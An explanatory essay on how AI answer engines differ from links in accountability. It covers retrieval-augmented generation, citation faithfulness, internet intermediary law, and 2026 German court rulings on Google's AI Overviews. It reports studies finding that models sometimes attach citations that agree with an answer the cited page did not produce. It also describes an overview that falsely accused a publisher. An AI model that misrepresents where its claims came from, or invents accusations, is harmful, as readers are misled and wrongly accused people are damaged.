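# Linking to sources versus reproducing content in AI answers

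## What is the difference between pointing to a source and reproducing its content?

A computer system can respond to a question by *pointing* to a page where someone else has answered it, usually with a link, or by *reproducing* the page's content. Reproducing includes copying the content, excerpting it and restating it in new words.

Early search engines mostly pointed to sources. They responded to a query with a ranked list of links, each with a line or two of text. An *answer engine* responds with generated text, usually with citations. Google added such text to its results pages in May 2024 as AI Overviews, and later introduced a conversational version, AI Mode. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot also search the web and answer in prose. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025), in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, a report for the research organisation AI Forensics, argue that such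 products blur the line between finding information and generating it. They conclude that a host can take down existing content, but a company that wants to stop a bad generated answer has to prevent or redirect it as it is generated.

Accountability may be lost when answers replace links. Accountability means that a reader can identify a party and ask it to explain a statement, can check the statement, and can get an error corrected or remedied. An ordinary web page can meet all of these conditions. In March 2025 the University of British Columbia announced in *Saturn still reigns supreme as moon king with 128 new moons* that the International Astronomical Union had recognised 128 more moons of Saturn. In a note dated 17 March, the university added that the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the records of such discoveries, had matched 21 of the moons to objects that astronomers saw in 2004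 and then lost, so the official credit went to a different team. Anyone who doubts the announcement knows whom to write to and can see what the university changed and when.

### One question, five answers

The number of Saturn's moons is a good test case because it has one accepted value at any given time, but that value keeps changing. An older version of NASA's *Saturn Moons Facts* gives 146. The 128 additions brought the total to 274. Cooper's *Astronomers keep finding new moons of Jupiter and Saturn* gives 285 for March 2026, and *Six Moons of Saturn* (Nemiroff and Bonnell, 2026), the 11 August entry on Astronomy Picture of the Day, gives 293 for June. An AI system asked for the number might draw on that entry or on pages like it.

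| What the reader gets | Who wrote the words | Who can correct them | How to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare link | The page's authors | The page's authors; the link then leads to the new text | Open the page and read it |
| A link with a snippet | The page's authors, though the search engine chose the excerpt | The page's authors, and then the search engine when it refreshes its copy | Open the page and read around the excerpt |
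| A verbatim quotation with a link | The page's authors | The authors can correct the original; only the party quoting it can change the quotation | Search the page for the exact words |
| A generated summary with citations | A language model | The operator of the answer engine; publishers can correct only their own pages | Open each cited page and compare it with each claim |
| A generated answer without citations | A language model | The model's developer or the operator of the service | Look for a source from scratch |

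A search snippet reproduces a small part of a page, so pointing and reproducing overlap even without AI. The snippet can also be out of date, because the search engine takes it from a stored copy that doesn't change until the engine fetches the page again. Even when the copy is recent, the page itself can be out of date. For example, a snippet from a version of NASA's *Saturn Moons* that lists 274 confirmed moons would give an outdated number. The reader would be misinformed, but one click would show that the number came from NASA and dated from March 2025.

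A quotation is the easiest form to check. If a system prints that "as of June 2026 the ringed gas giant had 293 confirmed moons" and links to the entry, the reader needs only to search the page for the string. The trouble comes later, since a quotation goes on circulating after the authors have revised the original. (In this case the date inside the sentence is some protection.)

Generated text is harder. Suppose an answer engine produces the sentence "Saturn has 293 confirmed moons, more than any other planet" and cites two pages for it: the entry by Nemiroff and Bonnell, and *Saturn's moons and rings* from DLR, the German space agency. The first page supports both claims. The DLR page, last updated on 27 October 2026, gives the same count but wrongly places Saturn second, after Jupiter. JPL's *Planetary Satellite Discovery Circumstances* lists only 115 moons for Jupiter. To learn that the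 second citation contradicts half of the sentence, a reader has to open both pages and compare them with it claim by claim.

DLR can correct its ranking whenever someone points out an error, but it cannot correct the answer engine's sentence. A correction on a publisher's page reaches the generated answer only if the engine fetches the page again and generates new text from it. Google advises site owners to check their pages for factual errors and update them, so that its generated responses represent their content accurately. This helps only with errors that began on the publisher's page.

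The last row of the table covers an answer such as "Saturn has 146 moons", from a model whose training text included the older NASA page. It looks as certain as the right answer, but it has no link to open, so a careful reader has to search for one. NASA appears to have since replaced the number with "hundreds of moons" in what looks like a newer version of the page, *Saturn Moons: Facts*, but that revision doesn't change a model that has already been trained.

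### What training leaves behind

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with some text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this with other text an enormous number of times. A sentence about Saturn's 146 moons shifts a great many weights by tiny amounts, and sentences about tax law and football shift many of the same weights. After training, the model has a strong tendency to continue "Saturn has" in a particular way, but it has no entry for the page where the fact appeared, its author or its date.

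*Parametric memory* is the information stored in a model's trained weights, also called parameters. This information can be very detailed. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, the US Copyright Office reasons that if a model can output a near-verbatim copy of a training text that nobody gave it in the prompt, the text must exist in some form in the weights. However, the weights contain no separate record of a statement's *provenance*, meaning the source it came from.

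In training data attribution, researchers try to work out after the fact which training documents influenced a model's output. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the aim as estimating how the output would change if one training document had been missing. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the document, but this takes a lot of compute, and the result is noisy because training is partly random. Other methods use less compute by looking for text that resembles the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) searches the training corpus for passages similar in meaning to the output, and notes that the similarity scores do not derive from the model's own computation.

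Resemblance can mislead, since many pages about Saturn resemble one another. *DataDignity* (2026) therefore describes a test on 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented subjects. The researchers expose a model to the articles, ask it questions, and check whether an attribution method can rank the true source above decoys that share its topic or wording. Such methods may well improve, but they produce a ranked list of likely sources that someone still has to read and judge. Ordinary chatbot answers don't come with such a list.

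### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

The usual remedy is to fetch documents in response to a question and include them in the model's input when it writes its answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and the name is usually shortened to RAG. They objected that parametric memory was hard to revise and gave little insight into why a model produced a given prediction.

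The system may first search for the user's own words or have a model generate several related searches. Google calls the second method query fan-out. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model adds searches for the best herbicides and for ways to prevent weeds.

For the search step, Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about a hundred words each. One neural network turned every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and another did the same for the question. The system then looked for the passages whose vectors best matched the question's. Ranking determines which of these passages are kept. The 2020 system kept the top five or ten in training, while Google relies on the ranking systems behind its ordinary search results.

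The software then places the chosen passages and the question in the model's *context*, the text that the model receives as input. This doesn't change the weights, and an operator can update the source material by editing or replacing a document. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) calls this advantage "direct writability" and points out that it is lost when knowledge is compressed into parameters.

Now the model generates the answer, one token at a time. For the simpler of their two versions, Lewis and colleagues write the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

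$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

Here $z$ runs over the top-ranked passages, and $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the probability the retriever assigns to each. The product multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each of which depends on the question, the passage and the preceding tokens. The subscript $\theta$, which appears in every factor, stands for the generator's weights, or parametric memory. Answer engines today generally put all the passages into one context instead of averaging over them, but they still use the generator's weights to produce every token.

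Finally, citation markers are the small numbers or link icons beside a statement. Some systems add them after finishing the answer, by running a separate search for pages that match it. Others instruct the model to insert them as it writes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) used the second method in *How Do LLMs Cite?* They gave a model a one-line document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, asked for the capital, and told the model to add a bracketed number only where it had taken information from the document. The model predicts a marker like this as it does any other token. Van Dort and Heuss conclude from their experiments that the process that produces the marker can run separately from the one that produces the answer.

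Google's guide for site owners and its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* both describe the links as leading to pages that *support* the information in the response. A page can support a sentence even if the sentence didn't come from it. In May 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced changes to how Google shows links in these products. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reports that the changes include more links placed near the text they support. This helps readers find the page to check more quickly, but it doesn't show whether the model drew on that page.

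### Two origins in one answer

That question arises because a model still uses its memory when it is given documents. Lewis and colleagues saw this in their first experiments. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A program that could only copy answers from passages would have scored zero in those cases. Some of the correct answers may have come from clues in the passages, so the figure may overstate how often the system answered from memory.

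Lewis and colleagues also had the system write quiz clues and tracked how much each document mattered to each word. As the system generated the title *The Sun Also Rises*, one document stood out at the word "Sun", and after that no document mattered much more than another. When they then gave the words "The Sun" to a version of the generator without any documents, it completed the title.

Newer models differ in how much they rely on retrieved text and how much on memory. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) counts the questions that models answered correctly from memory but got wrong once retrieval was on. Some models often abandoned a correct answer because of a misleading passage, while others mostly kept their original answers. *IRB* (2026), a study of how to build factual tests, reports the odd result that irrelevant search results could help with questions that rest on a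 false premise. The model ignored those results and relied on its internal knowledge, which was enough to spot the false premise.

In the cited sentence about Saturn, the number 293 may well come from a retrieved page, if the model's training ended before June 2026. The words "more than any other planet" could come from the page or from the model's weights, which have probably contained that claim for years. The citation marker looks the same in either case.

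In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the source supports the statement, and *faithful* if the source also had a causal influence on the statement. For example, a model can name Berlin as Germany's capital from its training alone and then attach a page that agrees, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

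## Why did internet law treat links differently from copies?

Legislators and judges decided to treat text and links differently long before answer engines existed. Whoever writes or publishes something is responsible for it, but an *intermediary*, a service that carries, stores or locates content made by others, is responsible for that content only in limited circumstances.

US copyright law treats a video site that stores a user's upload almost exactly like a search engine that links to it, even though the video site holds a copy. Judges developed the sharper distinction between linking and copying in disputes over image search, news clippings and embedded photographs.

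### Two American statutes

Section 230, enacted in 1996, applies to defamation and most other complaints about online content. Under its central rule, a court may not treat an online service, or one of its users, as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Congress defined the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it.

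Suppose someone falsely claims on a forum that a named dentist is a fraud. The dentist can sue the person who wrote the post but not the forum, and it makes no difference whether the forum stores the post or only links to it. Cox (2022), in *Section 230 Retrospective*, describes the principle as liability for whoever creates illegal content, with protection for platforms unless they are complicit in creating or developing it. (Cox co-wrote the section as a member of Congress.)

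The word "development" is hard to interpret. The services Congress had in mind include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", so a company can do a good deal to other people's material and still qualify. But the company is itself a content provider for anything it helps to develop. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The case concerned Roommates.com, a site that matched people looking for shared housing. The site lost its protection for a questionnaire that required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, but kept it for a box in which users could write whatever they liked.

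A complaint doesn't end the protection either. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), another appeals court reasoned that if a service became liable once it was notified, it would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about.

Congress left intellectual property out of section 230 and dealt with copyright two years later, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code creates *safe harbours*, which free intermediaries from liability for others' content if they meet set conditions. Congress feared that crippling damages would stifle investment in the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*. The safe harbours cover carrying data, caching it, storing it for users and helping people find it. To qualify, a company that carries or caches material must not modify its content.

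Section 512(c) covers storage at a user's direction, and Section 512(d) covers "information location tools", such as a search engine that links to infringing material. Their conditions are worded almost identically. The company must not know that the material infringes copyright, or know of facts that make this apparent. If it finds out, or if a copyright owner sends a proper notice, it must quickly remove the material or disable access to it. It also must not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.

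The rules for links and copies differ mostly in the removal process. A notice to a host identifies the infringing material, while a notice to a search engine identifies the link. If a host removes a user's upload after a notice and wants protection from that user's claims, it has to tell the user. It must also forward any counter-notice to the person who complained, and restore the upload within 10 to 14 business days unless that person goes to court. Congress required none of this for links. A search engine can drop a page because of a mistaken complaint without telling the page's owner, although the page stays online and readers can still reach it in other ways.

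A search engine's burden under section 512 is therefore only slightly lighter than a video site's. Neither provision clearly covers a company that makes copies for its own purposes, as search engines constantly do. Courts have mostly judged those copies under fair use, which requires them to weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market.

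### Thumbnails, frames and snippets

The photographer Leslie Kelly sued Arriba Soft, an image search company whose crawler had copied 35 of his pictures to make thumbnails. The Ninth Circuit, in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), held that the thumbnails were fair use. They lost clarity when enlarged, so they couldn't replace the originals, and they served a different function by pointing people to images. The court expected the search engine to "guide users to Kelly's web site rather than away from it".

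Arriba also used *in-line linking* to show the full-size pictures. Code on its page made the user's browser fetch a picture from the original site and display it within Arriba's page, so that a user would not realise where it came from. The court ruled in 2002 that this infringed Kelly's copyright. It later withdrew that opinion because the parties had not adequately raised the issue, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *“Fair Use” on the Internet*.

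The issue returned when Perfect 10, which sold photographs of nude models, sued Google and Amazon. Other websites had republished the photographs without permission, and Google Image Search had indexed those sites. Google kept thumbnails on its own servers. When a user clicked on one, the browser loaded the full-size photograph from the third-party site into a window with Google's material at the top, a practice called *framing*.

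In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2007), the Ninth Circuit endorsed what the trial judge had called the *server test*, under which a company displays an image if its own computer stores the image and sends it to the user. The court derived the test from the Copyright Act, which defines displaying a work as showing a copy of it, and a copy as a material object in which the work is fixed. Google stored a copy of each thumbnail, but it stored only code giving the address of each full-size photograph. Perfect 10 objected that Google's framing of the photographs made Google appear to be showing them. The court replied that copyright law, unlike trademark law, doesn't protect owners against consumer confusion.

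As a result, Google needed a defence for the thumbnails but not for the full-size images, at least against the claim of direct infringement. The court decided that Google's fair use defence would probably succeed, since a search engine turns an image "into a pointer directing a user to a source of information". Free thumbnails might have damaged Perfect 10's market for reduced-size images for mobile phones, but the trial judge had not found that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to use on a phone.

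The court held that Google could still be liable for contributing to the other sites' infringement by linking to them if it knew that specific infringing images were available through its search engine, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and did not take them. It sent the question of whether Google met those conditions back to the trial judge.

Some judges have since rejected the server test. In Goldman v. Breitbart (2018), a federal judge in New York held that news sites had displayed a photograph of the football player Tom Brady by embedding tweets that contained it, even though the file was on Twitter's servers. Another New York judge reached the same conclusion in 2021 about an embedded video of a starving polar bear. The courts disagree about the definition of "display", which covers showing a copy by means of "any other device or process". The Ninth Circuit took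 this to require that the company possess the copy it shows. The New York judges thought that embedding was itself such a process, so the file's location didn't matter. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit applied the server test again, to photographs that BuzzFeed and Time had embedded from Instagram. A publisher's liability for an embedded picture may therefore depend on where in the United States the photographer sues.

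A copied excerpt is easier to defend as a pointer to its source if readers click through to that source. Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, crawled about 162,000 websites a day, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc.* It sent paying subscribers excerpts from news stories that matched their searches. The Associated Press sued over excerpts from its articles, and Meltwater argued that it was acting as a search engine. In 2013, Judge Denise Cote of the Southern District of New York rejected Meltwater's fair use defence. According to the IT Law Wiki, subscribers clicked through less than 1% of the time, which the court took as a sign that the excerpts substituted for the articles.

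Techdirt, in *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights* (2013), called the click-through rate misleading because Meltwater might have been bad at finding relevant stories, or readers might not have found the Associated Press's versions worth opening. The objection is reasonable, since the rate alone doesn't show why people didn't click. But Meltwater's customers were paying for these reports, so it is hard to believe that most of them found the excerpts useless.

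Google Books raised the same question on a much larger scale. Google had scanned more than 20 million books, many of them still in copyright, and let the public search them. It showed up to three snippets per search term, each usually an eighth of a page. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015) that both the scanning and the snippets were fair use. The snippets helped searchers decide whether a book was relevant. For example, someone looking for books about Einstein's theories could skip a book if the snippets showed that Einstein was the name of the author's cat.

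The court paid close attention to the limits Google had built in. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, and it showed no snippets from books such as dictionaries and cookbooks, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted. Researchers working for the authors' lawyers searched the plaintiffs' books for weeks but always recovered less than 16% of a book's text, mostly in scattered pieces. The court added that a coherent block of 16% would have raised "a very different question".

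The court also admitted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets. It gave the example of a student who wants to know when Franklin D. Roosevelt caught polio, finds the year, 1921, in a snippet from a biography, and no longer needs the book. However, copyright protects an author's expression and not the facts in it, so the court concluded that Google could have taken the year from the biography and answered the question itself. By this reasoning, a search engine that restates a fact in its own words may be safer than one that shows the author's sentence. How far this reasoning helps a company whose model writes whole answers is a separate dispute.

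### Links in Europe and Canada

The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 created liability exemptions for three kinds of intermediary service, which were *mere conduit* (carrying data), *caching* and *hosting*. Ershad Tavanadoost (2026) explains in *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI* that the exemptions were meant for providers whose role was technical, automatic and passive. The Directive had no counterpart to section 512(d). Its drafters left links and search tools for a later review, and some member states wrote their own rules in the meantime.

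In Google France (2010), Louis Vuitton complained that advertisers, including sellers of imitations, could buy its trademarks as Google keywords. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google could rely on the hosting exemption for the advertisements it stored if it had played a neutral role, without knowledge of the stored material or control over it. Google didn't lose its neutrality merely by charging for the service, but any role it had in drafting the text that accompanied an advertiser's link was relevant.

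Courts also had to decide whether, under copyright law, posting a link communicates the linked work to the public, which normally requires the owner's permission. In Svensson (2014), Swedish journalists objected to a website that linked to their articles on a newspaper's open site. The Court of Justice held that a link makes a work available, but the linker needs permission only if the link reaches a *new public*, meaning people the owner did not have in mind when first publishing the work. Anyone online could already read these articles, so the links were lawful. A link that let readers bypass a paywall would have needed permission.

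This test depends on the audience, while the Ninth Circuit's depends on where the file is stored, so their results can differ. In VG Bild-Kunst (2021), a German collecting society would license images to an online library only if the library took technical steps to stop other sites from framing them. The Court of Justice held that a site that gets around effective measures of this kind reaches a new public. Under the server test, the same frame would not be a display.

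In GS Media (2016), the court made liability for linking depend partly on what the linker knew. The Dutch site GeenStijl had linked to leaked Playboy photographs on a file-hosting site. The court held that a person who links without seeking profit usually can't be expected to know that the owner never consented to publication. It presumes that someone who links for profit did know, because it expects them to check first, but they can try to prove otherwise.

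The EU replaced the Directive's liability rules with the Digital Services Act in 2022, and again left the position of search engines unclear. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform* that the Act counts search engines as intermediary services but doesn't name them in any of its three categories. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had proposed giving them the exemption for caching, but the final Act left this out. The category matters because a host must act once it knows that content is illegal, while a caching service can generally wait until the original has gone or an authority has ordered its removal.

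Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosts because they store their users' queries. This seems a weak basis for liability, since complaints about search results concern the pages listed, which no user asked the search engine to store. But the other two categories fit no better, and scholars remain divided. Lorente and Gardhouse classify ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform. Its search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. The Act's heaviest duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to public health and democratic processes, can apply to services with at least 45 million.

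The clearest ruling that a link is not a publication comes from defamation law. In Crookes v. Newton (2011), Wayne Crookes sued Jon Newton for posting an article with links to pages that Crookes considered defamatory. Newton had not repeated the accusations. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that a link by itself never publishes the content it leads to. It treated a link as a reference, like a footnote, because readers have to take a further step to see the content and someone else controls what they find. Someone who repeats the defamatory content alongside the link does publish it. Two of the judges would also have treated a link as publication if the text around it endorsed the accusations.

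Restating someone else's fact in new words therefore generally avoids copyright infringement, but a writer who rewords someone else's false accusation can still be liable for defamation.

### Do the reasons for leniency hold up?

People who link to a page don't control its contents, which the page's owner can rewrite the next day, and this is a good reason not to treat them as its authors. But they do control the link, and the Ninth Circuit relied on this difference in Perfect 10's case. Google could not make other websites stop publishing the photographs, but it could stop helping people find them.

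A search engine also has some control over what its results seem to mean. When Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name, Google showed a snippet in which the words "indecency with a child" appeared just before it. The words came from the entry for a different case, which preceded his in a list of Texas court decisions. In 2016 a US appeals court held that section 230 protected Google, reasoning that it had not materially contributed to the content. That reading was generous, because the list was accurate and the false impression came only from the way Google's software had cut the text.

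Germany's Federal Court of Justice was less lenient about *autocomplete*, the feature that suggests searches as a user types. When people entered a businessman's name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud". The suggestions reflected what other users had searched for, but the court held in 2013 that they were Google's own content because its software had produced them. Even so, Google had to act only after someone notified it of a violation. Courts now face the harder question of whether whole sentences written by a model are the company's own content.

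Another reason for leniency is that intermediaries don't know what is on most of the pages they handle. The digital rights group EFF (2025) points to 5.24 billion social media users and argues that services could not possibly review everything those users post. But this reason applies to hosts as much as to search engines, which probably explains why sections 512(c) and 512(d) are so similar. It also doesn't fit a person who reads one page and decides to link to it. Newton could easily have read the pages that Crookes complained about, so ignorance would have been a weak excuse, and the ruling in Newton's favour has to rest on what a link is.

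How hard it is to check whether material is unlawful depends partly on technology. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit accepted that Google could not police other websites "without image-recognition technology", a finding no court could rely on today. But software that recognises a photograph still can't determine whether a website has a licence for it, or whether a dentist is a fraud. Better tools have made it easier to find copies of material already known to be unlawful, but they help much less in deciding whether material is unlawful in the first place.

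Leniency also seems fairer when the injured person can sue someone else. If the author of a page has to take it down, every link to it stops working, which is more effective than removing the links one by one. But authors may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. In GS Media, the file-hosting site removed the Playboy photographs when the publisher asked, but GeenStijl then linked to another site that had them. The Ninth Circuit also recognised this problem, and reasoned that copyright owners could not meaningfully protect their rights without some recourse against the services that help people find infringing copies.

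In Google Spain (2014), EU law was stricter with a link than with the text it led to. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed official notices about the auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who owed social security debts. Twelve years later the notices still appeared when people searched for his name. Spain's data protection agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had been legally required to print the notices, but upheld his complaint against Google. The Court of Justice agreed that a search engine may have to remove such links from searches for a person's name even if the page itself is lawful and stays online. A search for a name gives anyone a structured overview of that person's life, and the court considered this a separate intrusion from the original publication.

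Finally, courts gave a lot of weight to the usefulness of links and search engines, which liability might reduce. They accepted thumbnails and snippets partly because search benefits the public. In Field v. Google, one of the cases in the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Search Engines*, a district court even found that Google had not infringed a writer's copyright by giving readers access to complete cached copies of his pages, which he could have prevented by adding a simple tag to them. But many useful businesses have to pay for what they use, so public benefit alone can't justify leniency. The search cases also relied on the argument that the copies would not replace the originals, and in Kelly's case the court expected them to bring the photographer visitors. That argument becomes weaker as more readers stop at the copy, as Meltwater's subscribers apparently did.

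Some legislators have decided that platforms should sometimes pay even for links. Australia's news bargaining code of 2021 and Canada's Online News Act of 2023 were designed to make large platforms pay news publishers, and both counted linking to news as making it available. Supporters argued that the platforms were earning advertising money from news that others had paid to produce. Opponents replied that links bring publishers readers for free. In Canada, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram, and Canadian publishers lost the readers those links had sent them. The EU had taken a narrower approach in 2019, when it gave press publishers a right over online uses of their articles but exempted hyperlinks and very short extracts.

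## Who answers for a false statement in a cited AI summary?

If an answer engine makes a false statement about someone and cites a page for it, that person could try to hold either the page's author or the engine's operator responsible. Holding the author responsible works only if the page contains the statement. The most detailed judgment so far, from Germany, concerns an AI Overview that accused a company its first source never mentioned.

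### The Munich case

In January 2026, someone typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google. Autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam", and the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes". According to the overview, the shop was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, ignored their letters, and kept changing its name so that people could not trace it. The overview ended with advice that included refusing to pay and finding a specialised lawyer.

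Six days later, the same search produced a different overview that also began with "Yes". It gave another company's name as an alias of the shop and warned of invoices for "premium gold packages" after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

Google's system had apparently confused the publisher with other businesses. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to them. The first source was a law firm's article that warned readers about somebody else and did not mention the publisher.

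The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, so they submitted the complaint again. A search on 10 February still returned much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were better and even included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

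The publisher and one of its subsidiaries applied for an interim injunction. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich granted most of their request in LG München I (2026). Google must not repeat the prohibited statements and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court did not accept that the better overviews had settled the matter, because the text varies from search to search and Google could not rule out the old claims returning.

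### Why the court held Google responsible

A German court can order a *Störer* ("disturber") to stop violating someone's rights, even if the Störer is not at fault. A direct Störer causes the violation, while an indirect Störer contributes to it, for example by helping people find an unlawful page, and has lighter duties. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine has to act only after it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

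Google wanted the same treatment for AI Overviews. It argued that they automatically display other people's information, and that the publisher's complaints had not revealed an obvious violation. It also said it could not know whether the publisher had any connection with the other companies.

The court decided that the overviews were Google's own statements because they summarised and evaluated the search results in new words and under new headings. The opening "Yes" and the advice on what to do both went beyond presenting links. The court also reasoned that Google had chosen to offer the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms. It gave most weight to the claims that did not appear in any of the linked pages, such as the connection with the other companies.

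Google replied that sensible users can see from the links that an overview rests on other people's pages, can check those pages, and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this does not excuse a false statement. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, which are liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview was complete and understandable, and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court also noted that Google's argument undermined its own product, because an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links.

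This matters for the hope that citations will restore accountability. A citation gives readers a way to discover an error, but in the court's view it does not shift responsibility for the error to them or to the publisher of the cited page.

Next, the court asked whether Google could have checked the text. The Federal Court of Justice had been lenient with search engines partly because they have no contact with the people who wrote the pages they list, and so can't easily find out whether an accusation is true. But Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. In this case the comparison would have been easy, because the publisher's name didn't appear in the law firm's article. A comparison would not help when an overview accurately summarizes a false article. Google would then have to investigate the facts, and it is in no better position to do that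 than it is with ordinary search results.

The 2018 ruling also rested on the view that people could not use the internet without search engines. The court saw no such need for AI Overviews, because a list of links already makes the mass of information manageable. At the hearing, Google suggested that liability would make AI search impossible but offered no evidence.

Finally, the court considered what would happen to victims if Google were liable only for obvious violations. The publisher could not have sued the law firm, which had never accused it of anything. Unless the falsehood was obvious, nobody would have had to stop it. This is probably the court's best argument, because the usual case for leniency towards links assumes that the injured person can sue someone else.

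Google could not rely on the Digital Services Act either. The court held that a company making its own statements is not merely hosting those of others. It added that the Act's exemptions still allow courts to order a service to stop a violation.

The judgment, which Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) calls ground-breaking, may have a more modest practical effect because the court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. The court suggested that a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, and Google had received one by email and another through its form. Google clearly lost the right to ignore complaints about violations that are not obvious. The case also concerned only an order to stop. To win damages, the publisher would normally have to show that Google was at fault.

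### A perfume case in Berlin

Four days later, a regional court in Berlin ruled for Google in LG Berlin II (2026). The applicant belonged to a group that sells well-known perfumes. When users asked for "fragrance twins", meaning cheaper imitations, AI Overviews and AI Mode listed companies that sold them and linked to their websites. If a user named one of the group's perfumes, the answer included imitations of it. The applicant argued that Google was using its trademarks to advertise the imitations.

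Under EU law, a company uses a trademark only if it controls the use and the mark forms part of its own commercial communication. In Google France, the Court of Justice held that Google does not itself use a trademark when it lets advertisers buy the mark as a keyword. The Berlin court reached the same conclusion about generated text.

The court reasoned that a reasonably attentive user does not expect Google to create its own content. Such a user sees the links, snippets and preview images and understands that the AI is summarising search results in a new format. Google therefore did not need to distance itself from the text. The court also found that Google did not steer the content, which depended on what other people had published and how well it matched the query.

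Google sometimes showed advertisements for imitations directly above an overview. The court did not think this mattered, because Google earned nothing from the links inside the text and the perfume seller had not shown that the AI favoured Google's advertisers. A separate claim under unfair competition law failed because a perfume seller and a search engine are not competitors.

### Do the two rulings conflict?

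SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes both cases as raising essentially the same core question of when a platform has to treat AI output as its own statement. But the publisher had to show that Google was responsible for statements that damaged the publisher's reputation, while the perfume company had to show that Google was using the company's marks in Google's own commercial communication, which is much harder. A magazine that recommends imitation perfumes is clearly the author of its recommendations, but it is not necessarily advertising the perfumes as part of its own business. So Google could be the author of both sets of overviews and still win the perfume case in Berlin.

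However, the courts disagree on the facts about the same product. The Munich court found that users had no particular reason to check the overview and that only Google had influence over the algorithms. The Berlin court found instead that users recognised the text as a summary of other people's content and that Google had no decisive influence over what it contained.

The Munich court seems closer to the truth about the operator's control over the summary. The Berlin court stated that the result depends exclusively on which published information fits the query. This is hard to reconcile with how retrieval-augmented generation works, because the model's weights affect every word, and the operator decides how the system ranks pages and what instructions it follows when summarising them. The Berlin court mentioned those instructions in its own judgment. But an operator can influence a system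 without controlling each sentence, and the Munich court gave this difference little attention.

One way to reconcile the rulings would be to hold an operator responsible for claims its system adds, but not for those it accurately passes on from its sources. The Munich overviews made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The Berlin summaries passed on comparisons that websites had already made, and the dispute was not about errors in the summaries.

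Neither court adopted this rule, though it would be sensible. LG Berlin II stated that its view of what users understand would hold even if the AI did not expressly refer to its source. The Munich court prohibited several statements that might well have had sources.

Google had submitted reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about the publisher, citing subscriptions they had paid for but not received, unfriendly service and unjustified payment reminders. The overview contained similar claims, including that the shop did not unlock digital content people had paid for. The court replied that reviews by unknown users do not prove that a claim is true. Since the claims were damaging, Google had to show that they were probably true, and it had not done so. Google could not present them as other people's statements either, because the overview had reworded them.

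That part of the judgment goes much further than the part about the mistaken identity. A review site that displays the same complaints in customers' own words generally has to act only after someone notifies it of a violation. By restating the complaints, Google took on the burden of showing they were true.

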